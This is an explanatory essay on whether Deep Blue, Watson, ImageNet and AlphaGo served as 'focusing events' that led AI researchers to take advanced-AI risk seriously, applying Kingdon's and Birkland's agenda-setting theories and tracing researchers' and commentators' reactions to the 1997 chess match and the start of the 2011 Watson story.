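# Did AI's Famous Victories Make Researchers Take Its Risks Seriously? Deep Blue, Watson, ImageNet and AlphaGo as Focusing Events

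## What is a focusing event, and can a harmless achievement be one?

A focusing event is a sudden, striking event that puts a neglected problem on an agenda. The term comes from political science, where the usual examples are disasters such as oil spills and nuclear accidents. Many people believe that a few public victories by artificial intelligence (AI) over human champions had a similar effect, leading AI researchers to start taking the dangers of more powerful machines seriously. Four achievements are the main candidates for such an event.

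- In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match in New York.
- In February 2011 Watson, IBM's question-answering system, beat the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with $77,147 to their $24,000 and $21,600.
- In the autumn of 2012 a neural network (a program that learns from examples) from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest in labelling photographs, with an error rate of about 15% against the runner-up's 26%.
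- In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one in Seoul.

Each of these was a capability milestone, a publicly recognised first in what an AI system can do. The problem they might have put on the agenda is advanced-AI risk, the possibility that AI far more capable than today's causes catastrophic harm, above all by escaping human control. The agenda here is the one AI researchers set for themselves. Journalists, the public and governments have their own agendas, and alarm among newspaper columnists doesn't show that researchers are alarmed. A focusing event would have to produce recognition among researchers, meaning that their field accepts that a risk is real enough to study and shows this in its members' words and collective acts.

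None of the four hurt anyone, which makes them odd company for oil spills.

### Kingdon's streams

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which drew on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He wanted to explain why a few issues get a government's attention while most do not. His explanation involves three processes, or "streams", that run more or less separately (Cairney and Jones, 2016, *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*). In the first, problems compete for attention, which shifts abruptly from one to another. In the second, specialists slowly rework each other's proposals until ideas that once sounded strange become acceptable. In the third, political changes, such as a new government or a shift in the national mood, give policymakers a motive to act or remove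 it. Major change comes when a problem, a remedy and favourable political conditions coincide during a short "window of opportunity".

A policy entrepreneur is a person or group that uses an opening to attach its preferred problem and remedy to an event. Kingdon compared such people to surfers waiting for a big wave, which they can ride but cannot make. The remedy is often older than the problem it ends up solving. For example, Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, but the American right had wanted many of its provisions for years, as Birkland (2019) points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*.

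A window can open because a statistic such as the crime rate worsens. But Kingdon thought numbers often need "a little push" from a focusing event, which can be a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience, such as a relative's illness.

Kingdon's example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, a technical achievement that harmed nobody. In American health policy it came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine, which people were already vaguely aware of. Kingdon held that a symbol catches on because it sums up what people already half sense, and that it reinforces a change that has begun but seldom starts one.

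Kingdon also held that events must be accompanied by ideas already in circulation or by similar events around the same time. The transport experts he interviewed mentioned aviation accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago a few months later. An accident that might pass for a fluke looks like part of a trend when another soon follows. On this reasoning, the spacing of the AI milestones matters. Nearly fourteen years separate Deep Blue from Watson, while Watson, ImageNet and AlphaGo all fall within little more than five.

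Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) still cites Kingdon's book to explain why some issues reach the agenda and others do not.

### Birkland's narrower definition

Kingdon's account of focusing events was too loose for anyone to measure much with it. The political scientist Thomas Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, tightened it in a comparison of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, call that study the gold standard among students of disaster policy and quote its four-part definition in full.

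- The event is sudden and relatively rare. Frequent events may lose their power to focus anyone's attention.
- It does harm, or it reveals the possibility of future harm.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or "community of interest", such as the people who live from a fishery.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time, which leaves officials little chance to prepare an account of it in advance.

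The wreck of the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska in 1989 meets all four. Television showed oiled birds and beaches in what viewers thought of as pristine wilderness. Environmental groups testified to Congress more often than before and named specific spills. Oil company representatives testified less often, and when they did, they talked about oil spills in general. According to Birkland, outrage over the damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

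In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania lost coolant and part of its fuel melted. The accident did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one. Here the nuclear industry was keen to testify. It argued that the accident was really a success because its layers of backup systems had worked. The debate over nuclear power was already polarised, both sides could fit the accident into what they believed, and the legislative results were less concrete than those of the oil spill.

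Three Mile Island is the closer comparison for a harmless achievement, because the fight was over what the event meant. Birkland cites work by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that the closed circle of officials and legislators promoting nuclear power had broken up by 1974, five years before the accident, and that the civilian nuclear option was by then dead for all practical purposes. Yet many people believe that the accident caused the collapse of the American nuclear industry. It is easy to make a similar mistake about AI and credit a famous match with a change of mood that had already begun.

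This is partly why Birkland writes of "potential" focusing events. An event can have all the right features and still change nothing, and no one can tell beforehand how much attention it will hold. Many disasters fail to produce the mobilisation that would change an agenda. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a survey of the research, makes the same point and adds that the concept remains underdeveloped. Researchers have to wait to see whether an event has any effect. Birkland has argued that the effects appear within about two years, though he allows that some fade much sooner and others last far longer.

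### How well the four achievements fit

| Birkland's criterion | *Exxon Valdez* | Deep Blue, Watson, AlphaGo | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden | Yes | The result was, the date was not | The margin was, the date was not |
| Rare | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the contest was annual |
| Harm, or a sign of harm to come | Visible harm | Only as a sign, and only on one reading | Only as a sign, and only on one reading |
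| A definable place or community | The Alaskan coast | No | No |
| Experts and public learn of it together | Yes | Yes | No, specialists knew long before the public |

The row on harm is the hardest to apply. Birkland's definition includes events that only reveal future harm, so it does not rule out a harmless achievement. But people can see that an oil spill is bad without any theory. A chess match looks like a warning only to someone who already thinks that a chess program is evidence about later machines, and that those machines could be dangerous. Both beliefs were disputed, and the event was supposed to spread them, but people who lacked them were unlikely to see it as a warning.

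If advanced AI escaped human control, the harm would also not be confined to one region or profession. The people who immediately lost something in these contests were the defeated players and perhaps their fellow professionals. They lost a claim to be the best at a game, which is a different problem from losing control of AI.

Birkland observes that in most of the literature, a focusing event is one that the main actors in a field cannot plan in advance for their own advantage. IBM and DeepMind planned their events, choosing the opponent and the occasion, and a company that stages an event is also well placed to explain it. ImageNet comes closer to a surprise, because the contest was scheduled but nobody planned the size of the winning margin. However, it lacked publicity, since a labelling contest for computer-vision researchers had a much smaller audience than a televised match.

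The fit is poor, but that may matter less than it seems, because an event can fall outside the definition and still change an agenda, though perhaps in a different way. DeLeo and colleagues checked the COVID-19 pandemic against the same definition, using mentions of infectious diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* since 1995. The pandemic did not meet the definition, since it was not sudden, experts had expected something like it, and it was not confined to any area. It still had a profound effect on what Congress and the newspaper discussed.

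Two earlier achievements suggest what that route might look like when nobody has been harmed. The Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit in 1957. The satellite was harmless, but a rocket that can lift a satellite can also carry a warhead. Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* reports the NASA historian Erik Conway's view that engineers in both countries had to push their political leaders to pay attention to space, and that the Americans were helped by a popular belief that the launch proved Russia's nuclear weapons could reach distant targets. These engineers fit Kingdon's description of policy entrepreneurs rather well, because they had a remedy ready when the satellite gave them an opportunity to promote it.

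The other case is Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, announced in the same year as Deep Blue's win. President Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, a body of 18 scientists and scholars, for a report. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *How Dolly, the first cloned sheep, sparked bioethical debate over ‘creating life’* (2023), the report mostly set out the religious, ethical and legal scholarship and ended by calling for more public deliberation. *Cloning* (2001), a study of leading American newspapers, found the furore more remarkable for changing the terms of debate, by making ethics a routine part of biotechnology coverage, than for any lasting effect on opinion or policy.

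A harmless achievement can, then, draw attention to a danger and even prompt officials to act. In both cases, though, it took only a short step of reasoning to get from the achievement to the feared harm, from a satellite to a missile or from a cloned sheep to a cloned child. Getting from a Go program to humans losing control of machines takes several steps, and researchers could object to each one. Later accounts can also exaggerate how much alarm an event caused. *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears*, which draws on newspaper articles, editorials and readers' letters, found no single story of the national panic that people now commonly remember.

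### Event or symbol?

The AI milestones may fit better among Kingdon's symbols. Birkland has since proposed removing symbols and policymakers' personal experiences from the definition of "focusing event" and keeping the term for sudden, unexpected and harmful occurrences. The argument is that symbols work differently from such events. An oil spill happens at a particular time and place, and it reaches the agenda even when some people would rather keep it quiet. Symbols have no such date, and people who want to win an argument make and spread them constantly, whether or not anything has just happened.

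Birkland qualifies this distinction in the same paper. He had once assumed that an event narrows debate by showing what went wrong, but he now doubts it. After September 11, it was clear that the hijackers had carried weapons through security and broken into cockpits that had no locks. Yet the debate that followed covered a wide range of aviation-security ideas, most of them old. Birkland argues that large events become symbols over time, and that people in a debate give them whatever meaning suits their goals. A famous match could easily become a symbol too, standing for whatever the speaker already thought about AI.

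Tanya Heikkila and Paul Cairney, whom Birkland quotes, define events much more broadly. They count elections, and they include "major scientific breakthroughs and technological changes" among unanticipated events. By that definition, all four milestones qualify. Birkland objects that technological changes may seem sharp and sudden but tend to build over time. This is a fair point about AI, where a headline result usually rests on years of incremental work that specialists have followed. But the result may still be sudden enough to act as a focusing event for people who haven't followed that work.

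Whether a win was a focusing event or a symbol affects what we should expect to find. If it was a focusing event, concern among researchers should be low before it and noticeably higher soon after. If it was a symbol, concern should already be rising beforehand for other reasons, and people should cite the win as an illustration in their arguments. A symbol may still have helped, as the CAT scanner did, by giving people a name for a diffuse worry.

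### A research field is not a legislature

Kingdon and Birkland were both explaining what governments do. Most of the usual measures of a government's agenda, such as bills, witnesses at hearings and mentions in the official record, have no direct counterpart in research. A field's agenda shows in what its members choose to work on, what their conferences accept and what funders will pay for.

The three streams also need translating. For researchers, a remedy is mainly a research programme, meaning a set of problems definite enough that a doctoral student could work on one and publish the result. Without one, a worried researcher can do little about the worry, and Kingdon's theory suggests it will fade. Politics becomes a matter of professional standing, including whether a topic counts as respectable and whether raising it puts funding at risk.

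The largest difference is in the audience. Birkland describes focusing events as unexpected by generalists, meaning elected officials, general reporters and the wider public. Specialists are harder to surprise. In 2001, an attack on the cockpit was not a new idea to people in aviation security. AI researchers are specialists in the subject they were judging, and many had some notion of how fast game-playing programs were improving, so they might have learned little from a win that astonished the public. Some of them had also built the winning system or hoped to build the next one. Unlike the oil companies after the *Exxon Valdez*, they had good reason to want people to talk about the event, though not necessarily about its dangers.

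The theory plausibly applies to research laboratories too. Kingdon adapted it from the "garbage can" model of how organisations make decisions, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. Cairney and Jones note that this model was originally about universities. Laboratories also have its basic ingredients, which are scarce attention, ambiguous problems and people who choose before they know quite what they want. But Cairney and Jones complain that the theory is too easy to use. One review they cite found 311 studies applying it since 2000, most of which engaged with it only superficially. Applying it to the four milestones is useful only if it produces tests that they could fail.

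### Three tests

Three questions, asked of each milestone in turn, do most of the work.

1. Did researchers' stated views change within about two years?
2. Did they act together, through panels, open letters or research programmes?
3. Did they name the event as their reason?

The first needs evidence from before and after the event, ideally from the same people. It also needs some care about which views changed. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will match humans at most or all tasks. A researcher who shortens a timeline after a surprising win may still not accept that advanced AI is risky, since one can expect powerful machines soon and expect them to be safe. The two-year limit is Birkland's rule of thumb. Under it, the window closes in May 1999 for Deep Blue, February 2013 for Watson, the autumn of 2014 for ImageNet and March 2018 for AlphaGo. Watson's window contains the ImageNet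 result, so either event could have caused a change of view in late 2012. Later reactions are still evidence, but weaker, because each extra year adds other possible causes.

Collective acts are the nearest thing a research field has to hearings and legislation, and they take more effort than a remark to a reporter. Their content still matters, because a panel that concludes that the danger is remote shows that researchers paid attention to the subject but does not show recognition.

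The third question guards against the Three Mile Island mistake. If researchers became more concerned after a win but gave other reasons, such as a book, a colleague's argument or the general pace of progress, the timing is weak evidence that the win caused their concern. What people said at the time is better evidence than what they recalled years later, when the milestone had already become part of a familiar story. A researcher who voiced the same fear before a win and cites the win afterwards is using it as a symbol. The strongest evidence for a focusing event would be a researcher who was on record as unworried, changed position within months of the win, and gave it as the reason.

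## How did researchers react when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997?

Most AI researchers saw Deep Blue's win as a result about chess. Some admired the engineering, some thought the field had spent decades on the wrong thing, and several had expected Kasparov to win. Those who published their reactions gave little sign that the win had made them see future machines as more dangerous. People outside the field did voice that worry, sometimes at length.

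### The match

Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of the machine 4–2 in February 1996, after losing the first game, and most experts expected him to win the rematch. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) recount the rematch from the viewpoint of computer-chess researchers in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. Kasparov won the first game comfortably. In the second, on May 4, he aimed for a closed position, in which pawns block much of the board and there is little to calculate. Computers usually played such positions without a clear plan, but Deep Blue slowly improved its position until Kasparov resigned. The next day, his team told him that he could have forced a draw.

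Kasparov was baffled that Deep Blue could find a bishop move he thought only the best players could find, then allow a draw he considered easy to see. He suggested that a human might have intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat instead explain both by how the program searched. It normally spent three minutes on a move but took about fifteen over this one, because the queen move it first preferred looked worse as the search went deeper. The bishop move kept the same gains without the drawback. The program missed the draw because it lay just beyond the depth it could search.

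Three draws followed. In the sixth game Kasparov chose an opening he rarely played, apparently made two standard moves in the wrong order, and resigned after 19 moves.

Charles Krauthammer's column *Be Afraid* (1997, now hosted by the *Washington Examiner*) quotes Kasparov as saying, "I'm not afraid to admit that I'm afraid." After the match, Kasparov explained that he gets scared when he sees something well beyond his understanding. But he seems to have feared Deep Blue as an opponent, not what computers might do to humanity, and within days he was demanding another match.

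### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue chose each move by searching through sequences of its own possible moves and its opponent's replies, then scoring the position at the end of each sequence. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so three moves by each side give 35⁶ sequences, or nearly two billion. With 480 chips designed for chess, the machine examined about 200 million positions a second, or some 36 billion in the three minutes available for an average move.

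Chess programs turn scores into a move with a rule called minimax, which the mathematician Claude Shannon described for chess in 1950. The rule assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose the opponent's best reply to move A leaves the program a pawn ahead, while the best reply to move B leaves it a knight behind. The program plays A, even if a careless reply to B would have let it win a queen. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning saves a great deal of work. Once the program has found one reply to B that leaves it a knight behind, it can drop B without examining the other replies, because B is already worse than A.

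The scores came from an evaluation function, a formula that adds up the good and bad features of a position. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007), an MIT thesis based partly on interviews ten years after the match, reports that the function covered up to 8,000 features and that the IBM team programmed most of them by hand with advice from grandmasters. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), a *New York Times* report, describes how the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played position after position against the machine and wrote down its bad habits. He noticed that Deep Blue exchanged pawns too early whenever the exchange would open a file (a column of the board) for a rook. The program needed to award points for a rook on that file even before the file opened, so that exchanging early would raise the score by less.

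Brute force was only part of the explanation, though commentators usually described all this that way. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), a pair of short articles by a grandmaster and two computer scientists, includes an estimate of how much the extra speed could have helped. The computer scientists, Herbert Simon and Toshinori Munakata, estimated that Deep Blue effectively had to consider four or five moves at each turn, after pruning. If each further turn multiplies the work by four, then doubling the speed, as IBM had done since 1996, adds log 2 / log 4, or half a turn, of look-ahead. If it multiplies the work by five, the gain is about 0.43 of a turn. Observers all thought that Deep Blue had improved by more than that would suggest, so Simon and Munakata credited most of the improvement to chess knowledge.

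### Four reasons to stay calm

The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, sorted the commentators into alarmists, who saw Deep Blue as the first of an approaching army of superhuman intellects, and deflationists, who saw it as an overgrown cash register. From here on, "the deflationary reading" means the view that a machine's win shows little about intelligence or about future machines. Most AI researchers who commented held some version of this view, though for quite different reasons, and at least one prominent researcher barely held it.

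In his Pulitzer Prize-winning book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had speculated that no program would ever be able to beat everyone at chess without also having general intelligence. Such a program might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis returned to this passage after the 1996 match, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, and called the prediction thoroughly disproved. Deep Blue could already beat almost anyone, but it could not answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one.

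Hofstadter's speculation rested on the premise that a program that could beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. When a narrow program came close to doing it, he gave up that premise rather than call the program intelligent. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he told the *New York Times* after the 1996 match, in a report that also appeared in the Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He called Deep Blue's single win in that match a watershed, but said it had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent.

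This researcher changed his mind on the record and named the event as his reason, but he lowered his opinion of chess and did not change his opinion of machines. He said he would "feel this is a terrible thing" if a computer produced music or literature of real artistic quality. That worry is about what makes human art special rather than about anyone's safety.

After the 1996 match, Drew McDermott, who taught AI at Yale, told his students that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, a longer version of an article for the *New York Times*, McDermott (1997) admitted his mistake and argued against the people who were "rushing to assure us" that the result meant nothing. He agreed with them that Deep Blue wasn't intelligent, because it could do so little. It could win a game but could not pick up a chess piece or talk about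 the game afterwards.

McDermott rejected the popular argument that Deep Blue lacked intelligence because it searched "blindly" through millions of moves. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to build it out of smaller steps that aren't themselves intelligent. Individual neurons presumably aren't intelligent either. Suppose a grandmaster's skill consists largely of comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions studied in the past. We call the result insight because the right position "just occurs" to the player, who is unaware of the comparing. If a computer did the same thing, we could see each laborious comparison and would call the process blind.

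McDermott and Hofstadter both compared playing chess to flying, but they drew opposite conclusions. Hofstadter said that one can play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings. For McDermott, denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess was like denying that an airplane really flies. If McDermott was right, "it's only calculation" is a bad reason for calm, since one could say it of any machine, however capable. He was calm because Deep Blue was narrow and he saw no big breakthrough coming. In his view, neural networks, which some people had hailed as a revolution, had become one more technique that works some of the time.

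John McCarthy, who named the field "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, was irritated. His book review *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), published in *Science* that June, recalled a Russian colleague's remark that chess is the *Drosophila* of AI, meaning that it could serve the field as the fruit fly serves genetics. But McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

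McCarthy pointed out that human players ignore most possible moves, and that they rule out a move because it resembles one that failed in a similar position. Early programs imitated both habits, but programmers dropped them when faster hardware made it easier to examine everything. People also divide the board into regions, think about each one and then consider how they interact, which chess programs never learned to do. McCarthy asked readers to imagine "wide chess" on a board of 8 by 32 squares. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but programs would be unable to search deeply. He thought Deep Blue's need for many millions of times as much computation as a human player showed how little anyone understood about intelligence. The historian Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, later concluded much as McCarthy had that brute-force chess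 had yielded few basic insights and drawn researchers away from more fruitful work.

Simon, one of the founders of AI, was the exception. He had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1996 he told the *New York Times* that he would call what Deep Blue did thinking. After the rematch, he and Munakata wrote an article that described the machine as a serious advance. They concluded that programs should learn patterns for themselves because human programmers cannot keep supplying them. They listed promising applications, from weather forecasting to medical diagnosis and financial analysis, but did not list any dangers.

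Simon's case suggests that a low opinion of Deep Blue can't fully explain why researchers were calm. Danny Hillis, a pioneer of the parallel computing that Deep Blue used, is another example. Hoekenga reports that Hillis expected people to build intelligent and even conscious machines eventually, and wrote in *Newsweek* that we would "get used to it". McDermott also thought that machines could in principle be intelligent, and told Hoekenga in 2007 that he didn't see this as a threat to humanity. All three at least partly accepted that Deep Blue was a step towards much more capable machines, but nothing they said about the match suggests that they thought such machines were dangerous.

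### Who did talk about danger?

A few people close to the field raised other dangers. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in *Why the Deep Blues?* that the public's distress was genuine but misplaced, because the people who built the machine were the winners. He worried about the habit of calling computers intelligent, which he said most computer scientists were comfortable with. In his view, people who believe a program is intelligent adapt to it instead of demanding a better one, like borrowers who take out loans they don't need to raise the credit rating that software gives them. He was warning about people overrating weak machines, which is almost the reverse of the risk from advanced AI.

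Talk of humans losing control came mainly from the press. *Newsweek* billed the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand", and its writer Steven Levy worried that computers were changing people's lives, including by eliminating jobs, faster than anyone could control. Schaeffer and Plaat accused journalists of creating "the false image of a technological monster" and playing on their readers' fear of the unknown. They called the win an important milestone in AI, but said it was small compared with the real-world problems researchers were trying to solve.

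Other commentators also had a low opinion of alarm. A week after the match, Saletan (1997) ranked twenty reactions by sophistication for the online magazine *Slate*. He put "Computers are conquering us" at the bottom, as the crudest and most common, and points about IBM's marketing near the top. He gave more respect to the idea that machines might take people's jobs without being intelligent.

### Krauthammer's case for fear

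Most of the alarmed coverage consisted of headlines and metaphors. Krauthammer, who wrote about politics, offered an argument.

1. In game two Deep Blue played so much like a person that grandmasters said they would not have guessed it was a machine. It had therefore passed the Turing test for chess. (In Alan Turing's test of 1950, a judge questions a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which.)
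2. Nobody had been aiming at this. Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, said that the team had made no effort to emulate human thought. Enough calculation had apparently turned into something like intuition.
3. Evolution produced the human mind in the same way, by making brains larger and more complex. There is no reason in principle why silicon could not also arrive at general intelligence, consciousness and a will of its own.
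4. Deep Blue's own builders already could not say exactly why it had made a given move. Its successors will move further beyond human understanding and control.
5. Sceptics reply that machines will never have feelings. If so, that makes matters worse, because the new beings would have logic and will without any of the emotions that restrain people.

He put general intelligence perhaps decades away and autonomous will perhaps a few centuries after that, so even this alarm was not urgent.

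Step two is the weakest. Hoane may well have been right that nobody tried to copy human thought processes, but the team worked hard to make the machine's play more human. Hoane's own job included turning Benjamin's observations into code. C. J. Tan, who managed the project, told the *New York Times* that Kasparov had prepared for a computer, "but we programmed it to play like a grandmaster". Much of what Krauthammer took for a spontaneous leap from quantity to quality came from people adding chess knowledge by hand for more than a year. That weakens the comparison with evolution in step three, but not the more modest claim that machines could in principle be intelligent, which McDermott and Hillis also accepted.

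The columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote that the scariest moment of the match came when someone asked Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's creators, about a particular move. Campbell replied that the system searches many billions of possibilities before it decides. Looking at some of the lines of play can give you an idea, he said, but "you can never know for sure exactly why it did what it did". Deep Blue could even choose different moves in the same position, because its processors exchanged results in a slightly different order each time.

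The people who built Deep Blue understood every rule it followed, but it performed too many steps for them to trace. A rough explanation was still often available. McDermott pointed out that chess masters could read a log of the machine's computations, and that this was why IBM would not show Kasparov the logs during the match. When Kasparov finally received printouts, he reasonably complained that they listed the lines the computer had considered but not why it had chosen one.

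A machine can also make a move nobody can fully explain without being beyond human control. Deep Blue's only output was a chess move. Krauthammer tried to connect the two ideas by suggesting that free will is what we call it when a complex system becomes unpredictable, but the weather is unpredictable too, and it has no will. He needed some reason to expect that later machines would pursue aims of their own, and he didn't really have one. Still, AI safety researchers later took very seriously the worry that people will come to depend on systems whose decisions they cannot check. In 1997 a political columnist raised it, and the researchers quoted above, who were mostly arguing about whether Deep Blue could think, did not pursue it.

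### IBM's account of its own machine

Van Gelder claimed that IBM was "at the forefront" of playing down the win because it didn't want the public to see it as a Dr Frankenstein whose machine had humiliated mankind. IBM's people praised Kasparov's insight and imagination, said that Deep Blue merely cranked out possibilities, and pointed to useful work the same computers could do in traffic control and on the internet.

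IBM's statements from the time largely support his account. In the FAQ on its website for the matches, IBM said that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence, as Korf (1997) reported with some astonishment in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* Simon and Munakata also noticed that IBM avoided speaking of AI and talked mainly about its parallel processor. Saletan quotes Tan as saying that the victory "shows what technology can do for man".

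IBM's motive for denying a connection to AI is less certain. Richard Korf, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave a more mundane explanation than van Gelder's. He argued that the term "AI" had a bad name because the field had promised too much and delivered too little, so a company that saw the matches as marketing would naturally avoid it. Korf wrote the body of his paper before the May result, so IBM was already denying the connection before there was any victory to be alarmed about. This somewhat favours his explanation, though IBM could easily have had both motives. The company has since changed its position, and its web page *Deep Blue* now describes the win as heralding a future in which supercomputers and AI could simulate human thinking.

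IBM did not talk researchers out of being worried, though. Several of them contradicted the company and gave Deep Blue more credit than it had. Korf insisted that Deep Blue's search method was among the oldest and most typical techniques in AI, and he wanted the field to claim the victory as a public relations bonanza. Simon and Munakata disputed the emphasis on hardware. McCarthy suspected that big companies found it easier to justify computer chess as publicity than as research. If IBM's version influenced anyone, it was more likely the press and the public, who knew less about how the machine worked.

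### The contrast with Dolly

The world had learned of Dolly the cloned sheep less than three months before the match. Saletan remarked that both events had set off a flurry of debate about their significance and consequences. Governments also acted in response to Dolly. Within days, President Clinton asked his bioethics commission for a report, and in early March he barred federal money for cloning human beings. Deep Blue's win prompted no comparable inquiry or restriction.

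The difference probably lay in what officials could do next. The technique that produced Dolly might work on humans with some adaptation, so there was a particular procedure to forbid and a particular kind of grant to withhold. A commission that studied such questions already existed. A president alarmed by Deep Blue would have had nothing so definite to ban, since the machine only played chess and IBM was only going to use it to help sell computers. Lack of attention can't be the reason, because more than 300 journalists had accreditation for the match, and IBM reckoned that its publicity campaign produced over three billion "impressions", counting each time someone saw or heard about Deep Blue. In Kingdon's terms, the match drew a great deal of attention, but no remedy was ready.

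### Applying the three tests

By May 1999, some researchers had changed their views about chess. Hofstadter decided after the 1996 match that it needed no deep thought, and McDermott admitted that his forecast had been wrong. Schaeffer and Plaat write that most of the computer-chess community had not expected the win so soon, although Hoekenga found that most researchers who followed the subject had thought it only a matter of time. None of this evidence shows a researcher becoming more concerned about the risks of advanced AI. However, it comes only from people who published or whom journalists called, so it would miss anyone who grew worried but did not say so publicly.

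The closest thing to a collective response from researchers was a workshop on the match, which the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held at its conference that July. Its papers are collected in AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997). If researchers had been alarmed, the workshop would have been an obvious place to say so, but the titles include "Deep Blue is Still an Infant" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough". DeCoste (1997), in *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies*, argued that the matches gave AI a useful baseline against which researchers would have to justify more complex methods. The psychologist Fernand Gobet (1997), in *Can Deep Blue™ make us happy?*, drew a lesson about the strict limits of human thinking. The only title that brings a dangerous machine to mind is "What's Wrong With Hal?", which refers to the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Titles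 are weak evidence of what people said at the workshop, but they suggest that researchers were discussing their methods and their field's standing.

Krauthammer, who wasn't a researcher, named the win as a reason for concern. People within the field cited Deep Blue for the opposite purpose, as an example of how far a machine could get without general intelligence.

Deep Blue's victory was therefore clearly not a focusing event for advanced-AI risk among researchers. It may have become a symbol of narrow AI, which would have made the next such victory easier to dismiss. But several of the reasons for dismissing this one depended on how Deep Blue worked, and they would be weaker if a program learned its own patterns or won a game that brute force could not handle. McCarthy had Go in mind as such a game. A Go position can offer up to 361 moves, compared with about 40 in chess, and computers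 still played Go badly in 1997.

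## Did Watson's Jeopardy! win in 2011 change researchers' views of risk?

AI researchers had formally discussed the loss of human control two years before Watson appeared on television. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of 25 researchers on the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked the panel to respond to concerns that humans might lose control of intelligent machines. Nineteen of its members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

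### Why AAAI convened a panel

Horvitz explained in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that he thought the field would sooner or later have to make some sort of statement, "given the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. Much of the talk was about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design still more intelligent machines, and about the "singularity", the moment of runaway change that might follow. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to the singularity, had promoted the idea in his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

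The newspaper described the researchers as "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI, which doesn't fit well with what the panel's chairs wrote. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described the field's progress as "relatively graceful" and said its own members openly found the pace somewhat disappointing. They noted that people were using AI more widely and relying more on automation, but they did not mention Deep Blue or any other famous victory. Some panelists thought the urgency came from non-experts.

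Overall, the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". One of its three groups suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. But the panelists also wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do, and some wanted to define an intelligence explosion well enough to study how likely it was. They had more definite concerns about nearer-term problems, such as criminals using AI and who is liable when an autonomous system makes a damaging mistake. Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told the *Times* that the meeting had changed his thinking and that he now wanted to speak out, particularly about the amount of personal data being collected.

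Researchers were therefore already paying attention to the risks of advanced AI before Watson, although most of the panel did not take the extreme risks seriously. If Watson was a focusing event, we would expect them to have been less comfortable by early 2013.

### How Watson answered a clue

In *Jeopardy!* the host reads out a clue, and the first of three contestants to press a buzzer may respond. A wrong response costs money, so contestants are better off staying silent when unsure. The clues cover almost any subject and are full of puns and indirect references. In *Building Watson*, Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) explain how their IBM team dealt with these difficulties, using the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" as one example.

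Watson first analysed the clue to work out what kind of answer was needed. It then searched stored encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and other texts, without internet access, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. Later steps could not recover the right answer if it was missing from this list. A quick filter reduced the list to about 100.

Next, Watson looked for evidence about each candidate, partly by repeating the search with the candidate added. More than 50 scoring programs rated the evidence. If a passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974," a program that counted words shared with the clue would give Ford and Nixon almost the same score. A program that compared grammatical structure would score Nixon higher, because the clue was about the person who received the pardon. Other programs checked places and dates. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector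 in Andalusia in 1594, Watson could rule out Thoreau, born in 1817, in favour of Cervantes.

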